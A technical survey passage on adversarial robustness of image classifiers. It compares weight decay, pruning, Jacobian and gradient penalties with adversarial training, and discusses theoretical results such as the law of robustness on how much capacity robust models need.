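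*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the adversarial formula as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − wᵀx − b)). This is correct for y = +1, but for y = −1 it has the attack lowering the loss. Galloway and colleagues pointed out the error, which comes from leaving the label out of the gradient.

Both objectives penalise ‖w‖₁, but adversarial training does so inside ζ and weight decay outside it. For 784 weights with an average size of 0.05, ‖w‖₁ is 39.2, and an attack with ε = 0.25 shifts the score by 9.8. The table shows how much the loss would rise per unit of ‖w‖₁ if the margin stayed the same, with λ = 0.0025.

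| Margin | Loss under attack | Charge per unit of ‖w‖₁, adversarial training | Charge per unit of ‖w‖₁, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.81 | 0.248 | 0.0025 |
| 9.8 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.0025 |
| 15 | 0.0055 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 |

At a margin of 5, the attack succeeds, and adversarial training pushes the weights down a hundred times as hard as weight decay does. Once the margin is well above 9.8, no permitted attack can succeed and the adversarial penalty almost vanishes. The weight decay penalty stays the same, even for an image that is already safe, so beyond a margin of about 14.4 weight decay pushes harder than adversarial training.

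Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore considered weight decay more pessimistic than adversarial training. They argued that it exaggerates the danger further when there are more than two classes, because it treats each class's score as if an attacker could perturb it separately. But a single perturbation affects all the scores, and it usually can't align with every class's weights at once. The exaggeration is even greater in a deep network.

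Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tried L1 decay on the first layer of an MNIST network. With a coefficient of 0.0025, the network got stuck at more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let it train but didn't improve generalisation. Adversarial training worked well on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a hundred times larger than the L1 coefficient of 0.0025. Galloway and colleagues object that the L1 experiment was one brief trial with few details, and that Goodfellow and colleagues reported no weight-decay experiment on the logistic regression model itself.

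### The case for weight decay

Galloway and colleagues ran that experiment by setting the initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, then training with L2 decay, which penalises the straight-line length of the weight vector. They also trained models from random starting weights with stronger decay, and another model with FGSM examples.

| Training method (3s against 7s) | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
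|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from the 2014 paper | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 decay, starting from the class averages | 4% | 59% |
| Strong L2 decay, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| Strong L1 decay, random start | about 4% | 43% |
| FGSM training | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay cut the error under attack by 40 percentage points and raised the clean error by 2.4 points, which Galloway and colleagues consider a good trade. Most of the gain came from the starting weights, which already gave an error of about 60% under attack and 5.2% on clean digits before training. A model with these weights compares each digit with the two class averages, much like the nearest-centroid classifier that Tanay and Griffin used as their reference. Training from scratch with L2 decay led to roughly the same weights.

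FGSM training still did much better against FGSM, at about the same clean accuracy. Galloway and colleagues don't count this as a success, because the model concentrated its weights on a few pixels. They attacked it by setting the pixels with the most extreme weights to 1, and about 20 changes reduced its accuracy to chance. The ordinary model withstood this attack but not FGSM, while the L2-decayed model held up reasonably well against both.

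A model that is more resistant to L∞ attacks can be less resistant to L0 attacks, as an invented example shows. Model A has 784 weights of size 0.05, and model B has only 40 weights, each of size 0.5. An L∞ attacker who moves every pixel by 0.25 can shift A's score by 9.8 but B's by only 5. An L0 attacker who changes ten pixels from 0 to 1, or the reverse, can shift A's score by 0.5 and B's by 5. The L∞ attack is limited by the sum of the weights' sizes, and the L0 attack by the largest few weights. FGSM training and L1 decay both reduce the sum, so both can leave a model that, like B, is weak against L0 attacks.

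The comparison was somewhat unfair, because Galloway and colleagues chose the pixels by looking at the weights of the FGSM-trained model and a heavily L1-decayed one, and didn't design a separate attack for the L2-decayed model. The L2-decayed model would probably still have done better against such an attack, since its weights are spread over many pixels.

### Translation and scaling

Galloway and colleagues explain the difference geometrically. Let d be an image's L2 distance from the decision boundary, counted as negative if the image is on the wrong side. The margin equals ‖w‖₂d, so the ordinary loss is ζ(−‖w‖₂d). Under an L2 attack with budget ε, it becomes

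ζ(−‖w‖₂(d − ε)).

Adversarial training thus shifts the data, treating every image as if it were ε closer to the boundary, or beyond it. Weight decay instead reduces ‖w‖₂, which scales the loss, and leaves the distances unchanged.

Scaling the weights moves the boundary only indirectly, by changing which images influence training. Suppose two images are at distances of 1 and 0.1 from the boundary. With ‖w‖₂ = 20, their losses are almost zero and 0.13, so only the closer image matters. With ‖w‖₂ = 0.5, the losses are 0.47 and 0.67, and both images matter about equally. A strongly decayed model therefore fits the bulk of each class instead of a few difficult examples, which is why its weights resemble the difference between the class averages.

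With ε = 0.5, adversarial training would treat an image 0.1 from the boundary as if it were 0.4 past it. If ε is so large that most images land on the wrong side, training becomes unstable, whereas too much weight decay only makes the model fit poorly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had suggested that the adversarial penalty could disappear during training. Galloway and colleagues reply that it disappears only when predictions are confident and correct, which is possible only when ε is small. On this task with ε = 0.25, they found that it didn't disappear.

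They also found that training failed when they raised ε to 0.5, but this is weak evidence against adversarial training. An attacker who can change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any digit into a uniform grey square, which no method could classify.

The scaling argument extends to some deep networks. In a ReLU network without constant terms, halving the weights in each of l layers multiplies the output scores by ½ˡ without changing the predicted labels. Galloway and colleagues assume the network has no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network. Shrinking the weights before a batch normalisation step has little effect on the output, so the argument doesn't carry over directly to networks that use it.

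### A small network on CIFAR-10

For photographs, Galloway and colleagues compared a four-layer network of about 185,000 parameters with the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues, which has about 250 times as many. They trained the small network with weight decay, but also with seven-step PGD examples after the first 50 epochs. Because both networks were adversarially trained, the comparison can't show what simplicity achieves alone.

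The result depended on the type and size of the attack.

| Attack | Small network | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, small budgets | Less accurate | More accurate |
| PGD, budgets above 40/255 | More accurate | Less accurate |
| 26% of colour values swapped at random | 63.1% accuracy | 31.7% accuracy |
| JSMA, up to 1% of values changed (100 images) | Attack succeeds 26.9% of the time | Attack succeeds 28.4% of the time |
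| JSMA, up to 5% of values changed (10 images) | Attack succeeds 88% of the time | Attack succeeds 89% of the time |

Under PGD, the small network led only from a budget of 40/255, five times the usual one. Neither network was of much use by then, as the small network's accuracy had already fallen to about 15% at 16/255. Its clearest advantage was against random swapping, which does not search for the network's mistakes. The two networks were almost equal against JSMA, an attack that picks the most influential values and sets them to their maximum.

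A second small network, trained in the same way but without weight decay, gives a better idea of what decay contributed. Under 20-step PGD with budgets below 16/255, decay usually added 3 to 6 points of accuracy to the adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues recommend using more capacity, but Galloway and colleagues advise against it, calling it an arms race that encourages poor generalisation to other attacks. The random-swapping result supports their advice, but the PGD results at ordinary budgets don't.

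### Weight decay without adversarial training

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested several regularisers on a larger scale and found that weight decay can make a network look more robust than it is. They trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with "excessive" weight decay, which increased during training. Under five-step PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network without regularisation. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%, so weight decay had only increased the number of steps the attack needed to find errors.

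Leaving out weight decay can also mislead a tester, because large weights can inflate the output scores until the loss is nearly zero, which masks the gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan repaired the attacks by targeting the second most likely class and by replacing ReLU units with smooth approximations when computing gradients. The table gives accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Standard PGD | Repaired PGD |
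|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 91.65% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Weight decay | 93.64% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Excessive weight decay | 91.52% | 1.85% | 0.63% |
| Cap on how far each layer can stretch its input | 87.34% | 7.50% | 2.25% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 89.75% | 12.80% | 12.79% |
| Adversarial training | 82.67% | 65.58% | 64.82% |

Ordinary weight decay improved clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. It would have looked useful if standard FGSM had been the only test, because accuracy under FGSM was 31.47% with decay and 21.90% without. The gain that Demontis and colleagues measured on two classes of digits didn't reappear in a deep network on photographs.

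Weight decay is more useful when added to adversarial training. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) varied its strength in a WideResNet trained against seven-step PGD. Too little weight decay led to robust overfitting late in training, and too much kept the network from fitting the training examples.

Their remedy adjusts the coefficient at every step to

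λ = c ‖∇w‖ / ‖w‖,

where ‖∇w‖ is the size of the loss gradient with respect to the weights and c is a constant. This keeps the pull of weight decay in fixed proportion to the pull of the loss. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 45.19%, with the best fixed coefficient they found, to 50.03%. Clean accuracy rose from 84.31% to 87.08%, while the norm of the weights fell from 35.58 to 7.11. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 22.53% to 27.15%. Smaller weights can therefore go with better robustness when the network also trains on adversarial examples.

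Weight decay doesn't always prevent adversarial training from failing. In 2026, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reported that a network given single-step training with plain L2 regularisation still lost its robustness in the later stages. Clipping outlying weights helped somewhat, but training remained unstable and could collapse again.

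### Pruning

Pruning reduces the parameter count directly. The usual method removes the weights closest to zero and retrains the rest, either once or in several rounds. Pruning can remove individual weights (unstructured) or whole filters or other blocks (structured).

Evidence on how pruning affects robustness is mixed. *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle, 2021) cites earlier work by Guo and colleagues in which sparse networks consistently withstood FGSM attacks better than dense ones. *Deadwooding* (Kaur, Fioretto and Salekin, 2022) cites evidence that pruned models are often much more vulnerable, and presents a method that combines pruning with adversarial training.

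Merkle and colleagues tried to settle the question by testing nine pruning methods, four network architectures and attacks in three norms. They did not train any of the networks on adversarial examples. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette with unstructured pruning. A compression rate of 4 means a quarter of the weights remain.

| Compression rate | Clean accuracy | PGD, L∞ budget 1/255 | L0 attack, budget 70 |
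|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unpruned) | 85.57% | 34.77% | 47.66% |
| 2 | 86.21% | 37.73% | 48.44% |
| 4 | 86.58% | 34.69% | 46.17% |
| 8 | 86.82% | 25.78% | 38.67% |
| 16 | 86.01% | 15.78% | 25.08% |

Removing half the weights raised robust accuracy slightly, and removing three quarters made little difference. At a compression rate of 16, accuracy under PGD had fallen by more than half while clean accuracy was still above its starting value, so checking only clean accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness. Under the L2 attack, some form of structured pruning beat the unpruned network even at high compression rates, which Merkle and colleagues couldn't explain.

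They suggest that mild pruning removes proportionally more of the network's "blind spots", but they didn't test this. It improved robustness only slightly, and each figure comes from only 256 test images, though it is averaged over five training runs. The perturbations tested were also tiny, and the unpruned network was still fragile, with accuracy falling to about 35% at 1/255.

Measurement problems may explain some of the disagreement. Merkle and colleagues assumed that gradient masking isn't an issue with pruning, but Lee and Chandrakasan had already found a case where it was. They pruned a WideResNet in rounds and tested it with L2 attacks. Without weight decay, removing weights lowered accuracy by more than 25 points under standard attacks, but by less than one point under the repaired attacks. The dense network had looked robust to the standard attacks because its loss was nearly zero,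 and pruning removed this masking.

With weight decay during retraining, pruning appeared to improve robust accuracy by 3.5 points, but the gain fell to less than 0.4 points under the repaired attacks. The ten rounds of retraining had added 100 epochs of decay, enough to slow the attack in the same way as excessive decay. Depending on whether retraining used weight decay, the same experiment could have seemed to show that pruning harms robustness or that it helps, even though pruning had almost no effect when measured properly.

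More recent work is less favourable to pruning. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) pruned an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by removing parts of each layer. Unlike the networks that Merkle and colleagues pruned, this one had real robustness before pruning. After retraining, its robustness deteriorated much faster than its clean accuracy, even when the retraining used adversarial examples.

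### Penalising the Jacobian

A developer can also penalise sensitivity to the input directly, without changing the network's size. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each output score changes with each input feature. For a CIFAR-10 network, it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalise its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They add this penalty in a second phase, after ordinary training, because using it from the start reduced accuracy more.

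If the scores are roughly linear around an image, the L2 distance to the nearest error is at least

lead / (√2 ‖J‖),

where the lead is the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, and ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. With a lead of 5 and a norm of 10, the distance is at least 0.35. Scaling down all the scores would gain nothing, and the ordinary loss discourages it by rewarding a large lead.

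Jakubovitz and Giryes measured the distance with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary as flat and steps towards it. The last column gives the average perturbation needed on CIFAR-10, as a share of the image's L2 norm.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.79% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 88.88% | 1.23% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 88.56% | 1.43% |
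| Jacobian penalty | 89.16% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 88.49% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the distance without lowering clean accuracy, and adding adversarial training improved it further. But the adversarial training in this comparison used the older method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy and hardly changed the distance. Jakubovitz and Giryes didn't compare their penalty with the more modern PGD training or test it against PGD attacks, so the table doesn't show that the penalty beats PGD training.

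Tests of newer penalties have been similarly limited. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises the largest row of the Jacobian, which corresponds to the most sensitive output score. This improved clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM and PGD for a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack with a penalty and reports greater robustness on MNIST. With default settings, test accuracy was 1 to 2% lower than the original model's, and the penalty needed more tuning than ordinary training.

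Penalties on the gradient of the loss have come closer to matching adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that adversarial training was about 5 points more robust but took more than twice as long. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found a similar gap on ImageNet with a Swin transformer, a large modern image network. Their penalty is ε‖g‖₁, the first-order term that adversarial training penalizes implicitly, and they computed it on clean images only.

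| ImageNet training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training, 3-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as adversarial training, but about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. The resulting network's clean accuracy was also more than six points below the ordinary network's, a kind of loss that adversarial training usually causes too.

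Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier gradient penalties to ReLU units, which make the gradient jump between neighbouring linear regions. To test this, they replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with smooth ones and trained both versions with the same penalty. The smooth version came close to adversarial training. In the ReLU version, clean accuracy fell sharply and robust accuracy barely rose. The two versions had the same number of parameters, as did the Swin transformers trained with and without the penalty.

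## Why robust classifiers need more capacity

Weight decay and gradient penalties limit how steep a model can be. Pruning a network, or starting with a smaller one, limits its number of parameters, which usually makes robustness harder to achieve. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the basic reason, which is that a linear model can't be constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs. Its score is wᵀx + b, with the same slope w everywhere, so if the score is flat around one image, w is zero and every image gets the same score.

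The output of a network with a hidden layer can stay nearly constant around each training image and change steeply in between. By the universal approximation theorem, one hidden layer with enough units can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right weights.

This argument applies to scores, but a label can stay the same even when the score changes. A linear classifier can keep its label constant around every training point if the classes are far enough apart, as in Tanay and Griffin's half-black and half-white images. It cannot do so when a flat surface can separate the points but not the regions around them, as in the earlier example with three points in a plane.

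Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy enlarged their MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly with ordinary training and misclassified 1.14% of clean digits, more than the smaller network did, but it did better than the smaller one with adversarial training.

### Attacks that more data can't fix

In the 2016 version of their survey, Papernot and colleagues try to separate attacks that a defender can counter with more data from those that require a richer class of models. Let H be the class of models available to the defender, and L the lowest average loss that any of them reaches on ordinary inputs. The attacker replaces the ordinary distribution of inputs with another.

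An attack may succeed only because training produced the wrong model from H. In the survey's example, H contains classifiers made of one or two straight lines. Some pair of lines fits the correct boundary well, but the training data lead to a worse classifier. Adding correctly labelled adversarial examples fixes this because H already contains a good classifier.

The survey calls an attack "α-effective" if even the best model in H for the attacked inputs has a loss of L + α. More data can't help against such an attack, since no model in H does better. The first theorem follows almost at once. If an attacker is present with probability q, every model in H has an average loss of at least

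L + qα.

The loss is at least L on ordinary inputs and at least L + α on attacked ones, so the average loss is at least L + qα, where q is the weight on attacked inputs. With L = 0.10, α = 0.30 and q = 0.2, this bound is 0.16. Choosing at random among several models in H doesn't lower it.

The theorem assumes that an α-effective attack exists. Papernot and colleagues don't determine when such attacks exist, but they give a drawing in which the correct boundary is strongly curved in a corner with little data. Their definition also doesn't limit how far the attacker may move an input, so the theorem doesn't show that small perturbations can be α-effective.

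### A flawed theorem about richer classes

The second theorem is meant to show that a richer class H′ helps. Papernot and colleagues call H′ "β-rich" if it contains H and if, for every distribution, its best model has a loss of at most

min{l, L_H − β},

where L_H is the best loss in H on that distribution and l is the lowest loss that any function could reach.

No class can satisfy this definition as printed. If a distribution always produces the same input, and some model in H classifies that input with zero loss, the best model in H′ would need a loss of −β or less, which is impossible because losses can't be negative. The definition makes sense with max in place of min, since H′ then improves on H by β unless it reaches the lowest possible loss first. The proof also uses the bound L_H − β, which is what max gives when l is far below L_H − β, as the theorem assumes.

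The theorem then states that some model in H′ has an average loss below L + qα − β. With the numbers above and β = 0.05, the bound falls from 0.16 to 0.11. But the definition already assumes an improvement of β on every distribution, so the theorem adds little to it.

The proof also has a gap. It takes the model in H′ that does best on attacked inputs, then assumes that the same model improves on H by β on ordinary inputs. The definition guarantees that improvement only for the best model on each distribution, and these may be different models. Applying the definition to the mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs instead shows only that the best model in H′ beats the best in H by β on the mixture, which restates the assumption.

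Papernot and colleagues add two warnings. The attack in the second theorem is effective against H, but if an attacker finds one that is effective against H′, the first theorem applies again. A richer class also needs enough data to avoid overfitting.

The version that Papernot and colleagues published in 2018 omits both theorems. It instead describes a paradox in which the complexity of a model's output makes the model hard to defend, but robust models need that complexity. The distinction between the two types of attack is still useful, but the case for richer models needs other evidence.

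### Tasks where every simple classifier is fragile

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks to prove that robustness can require a more complex classifier. In the first task, the simple classifiers are the linear ones. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of n features equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49.

Summing the features works very well on clean inputs. With n = 100,000, the sum averages 2,000 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of about 316, so errors are rarer than one in a billion. Random noise of up to 0.5 per feature hardly changes this, but an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000 and reverse the answer every time.

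A slightly more complex classifier solves the problem by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them, which removes any change smaller than 1. The adversarially trained MNIST network that Ford and colleagues tested seems to have learned a very similar method.

Using fewer features makes a linear classifier less vulnerable but also less accurate.

| Features added up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
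|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 0% |

With three features, the attacker can shift the sum by 1.5, so the classifier withstands the attack only if all three features are correct. Nakkiran proves a trade-off of this type for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. (The paper gives the average advantage per feature as 0.01, but 0.51 − 0.49 is 0.02, so its result for all linear classifiers needs a budget above 0.02.)

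Rounding adds little complexity to a classifier, but in Nakkiran's second task the gap between simple and robust classifiers is exponential. Each input contains a string of random bits z and one extra feature equal to ε times g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute. The label is g(z). A simple classifier can read the label from the extra feature, but an attacker allowed perturbations of size up to ε can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to compute g(z) from z.

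These two tasks prove that a simple accurate classifier can exist without a simple robust one. They don't show how complex a robust classifier for photographs must be, and Nakkiran acknowledges that a function as hard as g is unlikely to occur in nature.

### Wider networks under adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity. They started with an MNIST network that had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and then 64 hidden units, and repeatedly doubled all three numbers. They trained each size on clean digits, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 for both attacks.

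With ordinary training, larger networks resisted single-step attacks somewhat better. FGSM training gave no robustness against PGD at this budget. With PGD training, the smallest networks learned to give every digit the same label, although they could classify clean digits accurately after ordinary training. As the networks grew, the worst-case loss fell. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) estimate from Mądry and colleagues' plot that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million.

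A constant answer is a reasonable outcome for a network that can't do better, because no perturbation changes it. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 under any attack, while a network that is right on clean digits has a worst-case loss of 4.6 if an attack can push the probability of the correct class down to 1%.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a ResNet ten times as wide, but the added size helped less there. In the results compared earlier, the adversarially trained WideResNet was only about two points more robust than the ResNet-18, but about eight points more accurate on clean images.

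Mądry and colleagues conclude that a robust decision boundary is more complicated and therefore needs more capacity. But their small networks may have failed because no setting of their weights is both accurate and robust, or because such a setting exists and training doesn't find it.

### A small network that training can't find

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, answered this question for MNIST. Their smallest network has the same layer sizes as Mądry and colleagues' smallest. They trained it from scratch with PGD, and also pruned larger networks to the same size during adversarial training.

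One method prunes a network during adversarial training by alternating between two steps. The first trains the network adversarially as usual, but adds a penalty that pulls its weights towards a pruned copy of the network. The second recomputes the copy by keeping the filters with the largest weights and setting the rest to zero. The network therefore stays large while it learns, and gradually loses its extra filters.

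Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under 40-step PGD.

| Final size | PGD training from scratch | Pruned from size 4 | Pruned from size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 96.22% / 89.41% | 97.31% / 92.16% |
| 2 | 11.35% / 11.35% | 97.68% / 91.77% | 98.31% / 93.93% |
| 4 | 98.15% / 91.38% | – | 98.87% / 94.27% |
| 8 | 98.85% / 93.51% | – | – |

The 1s make up 11.35% of the MNIST test digits, so the failed networks classified every image as a 1. The smallest network can represent a robust classifier, since the pruned network does, but training from scratch rarely produces one. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the initial weights, with several optimisers and ten random seeds. They found only two exceptions to this failure, including one successful run out of ten with a common initialisation, and even these were much less accurate than the pruned network.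 Ye and colleagues attribute the usual failure to a saddle point, where the loss is flat enough to stall training.

Small networks trained from scratch with initial weights inherited from larger ones usually failed too, but a size-2 network with initial weights from a size-8 network reached 97.36% clean and 90.19% robust accuracy. The right initial weights can evidently replace some of the extra capacity.

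Several pruned networks were also more robust than the networks they came from. For example, pruning from size 8 to size 4 raised robust accuracy from 93.51% to 94.27%. All the figures may be slightly too high, because Ye and colleagues used loss on the test set to choose which version of each network to report.

Pruning helped much less on CIFAR-10, where size still mattered even when the small network had been large during training. The smallest ResNet reached 34.40% robust accuracy when trained from scratch and about 38% when pruned from any larger size. The largest ResNet, sixteen times as wide, reached 49.31%.

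### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke prove a lower bound on the number of parameters needed to fit data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of L2 distance between inputs. Their theorem concerns n training examples with d features each and has three assumptions:

- The model has p parameters, its output changes smoothly as they change, and their size is at most polynomial in n and d.
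- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of them is almost always close to its average. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy it, and so, for the theorem's purposes, do mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise, with variance σ², that the inputs can't explain.

Suppose a model's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by some margin γ. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

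(γ/σ) √(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant Λ can't take both values often, so at least one of them has probability at most about exp(−d/Λ²). A fixed function therefore fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/Λ²). A class with p parameters behaves roughly like eᵖ functions, so it is unlikely to contain one that fits unless p is at least about nd/Λ².

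The bound is nearly the best possible, because one can fit the data by placing a smooth bump of the right height on each training point and adding the bumps together. Storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) parameters, and the sum is smooth as long as the points are well separated.

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each. Fitting them takes about n parameters, or 5 × 10⁴, while fitting them smoothly takes about nd, or 1.5 × 10⁸. The table shows how the factor √(nd/p) falls as the number of parameters p grows.

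| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 185,000 (the small network of Galloway and colleagues) | 29 |
| 46 million (the WideResNet they compared it with) | 1.8 |
| 154 million | 1 |

### What the law implies for real images

The figure of 154 million treats all 3,072 values as independent directions, but photographs vary in far fewer. Bubeck and Sellke expect the law to hold with an effective dimension in place of d, and they prove this for certain curved surfaces. Salvatore and colleagues measured about 10 to 20 dimensions for CIFAR-10 photographs of one class. With an effective dimension of 20, smooth fitting would need only about a million parameters, far fewer than the WideResNet has. The right number could be higher, because a surface that occupies a small part of the space behaves as if it had more dimensions.

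The uncertainty is just as large for other datasets. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. They compare this with the 200,000 to 3 million parameters at which Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust, but call the comparison highly speculative. Ye and colleagues' pruned networks weaken the comparison further. The smallest has only about 13,500 parameters, counting the weights in its layers, yet it reached up to 92.16% robust accuracy.

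That network doesn't contradict the law, which applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. If the noise in MNIST corresponds to an error of a couple of percent, as Bubeck and Sellke suggest, the law may not apply to a network that misclassifies 3% to 4% of clean digits. But the network does show that useful robustness on MNIST takes far fewer parameters than nd.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robustly trained networks of the time. They suggest that there may have been no robust ImageNet models simply because nobody had trained a large enough network. Their estimate uses 14 million images and an effective dimension of around 2,000. It falls to about 2.6 billion parameters with the usual 1.3 million training images, and to about 50 million if the effective dimension is also reduced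 to 40, one of the estimates they cite.

The isoperimetry assumption also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it and concludes that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough on general distributions. More, Das and colleagues explain in *Does Order Matter* (2026) that the 2022 paper's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows only as n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound is hardly a constraint.

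Fitting below the noise level isn't a sensible goal in itself. More and colleagues prove that it forces a gap between robust training error and robust test error if the model is smooth enough. Suppose the noise variance is 0.04, the clean training error is 0.01 and no permitted perturbation changes the output by more than 0.05. The gap is then at least 0.04 − (0.1 + 0.05)² = 0.0175. Bubeck and Sellke themselves point out that the law doesn't apply if a developer stops training once the error reaches the noise level. The law is therefore best read as describing the model size needed to memorise noisy labels smoothly, rather than a minimum size for every robust classifier.

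### Where extra parameters don't help

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the width and depth of adversarially trained networks and found that more parameters didn't always increase robustness. Reducing capacity in the last stage (the final group of layers) could improve it. For a fixed number of parameters, some ways of distributing them across the network gave more robustness than others.

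Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied width under TRADES-style training in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* With the same weight on the stability penalty, wider networks were more accurate on clean images but changed their answers more easily under attack. Developers who tune that weight on a small network and reuse it on a wide one may therefore wrongly conclude that width doesn't help. Wu and colleagues recommend raising the weight as the network gets wider.

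These two results show that a developer can waste extra capacity by putting it in the wrong layers or leaving the training settings unchanged, not that small networks are generally as robust as large ones.

### Class complexity and the number of examples

If robust classifiers must come from a richer class, they might also need more training data. Hanneke and Shaeiri study this question in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026). They use the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, where a learner must reach a low error with high probability on any data distribution, and measure the complexity of a class by its VC dimension, v.

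When some classifier in the class makes no robust errors, about

(v + log(1/δ))/η

examples are enough to reach a robust error of η with probability 1 − δ, apart from a constant factor. Ordinary learning needs the same number, and the result holds for every set of permitted perturbations. Earlier bounds multiplied v by a second quantity that can be exponential in v. Omar Montasser proved the same result for this case independently and slightly earlier.

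For some classes, even with a VC dimension of one, every learning method that must return a member of the class fails. This includes choosing the classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training data, which is an idealised form of adversarial training. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead find the classifier in the class with the fewest robust errors on each possible subset of the training examples, then take a majority vote of these classifiers.

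To see why voting works, suppose the vote without one example would misclassify some perturbation of it. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example must then misclassify that perturbation, while every classifier trained with it succeeds. The pattern of failures therefore reveals which examples were left out. There are exponentially many ways to leave examples out, but a class of VC dimension v can produce only a limited number of failure patterns. Hanneke and Shaeiri deduce that at most 60v examples can cause such errors, however large the training set is. With v = 10 and 60,000 examples, that is at most 1% of the training set.

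The majority vote is usually more complex than any classifier in the original class. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that the vote may play a similar role to extra parameters, but they don't prove that the two are equivalent. Their result means that robust learning doesn't need more examples in the worst case, but it may need a more complex final classifier.

The guarantee has limits that matter for neural networks. It compares the learner with the best robust classifier in the class, so it doesn't help if the class contains no robust classifier, as with Nakkiran's linear classifiers. It also assumes the learner can exactly find the classifier with the fewest robust errors, which adversarial training only approximates. It covers the worst case over all distributions, so robustness can still require more data on a particular distribution.

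It also does not explain why very large networks generalise. Bubeck and Sellke cite a proof that any class that can robustly fit arbitrary labels on n well-separated points has a VC dimension of at least order nd. For such a class, the guarantee would require far more than n examples.

### Small weights and many parameters

The paradox that Papernot and colleagues described in 2018 mostly disappears once we specify how capacity is measured. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, while the arguments for larger networks concern the number of parameters or the functions that a model class contains. A network can have both many parameters and small weights.

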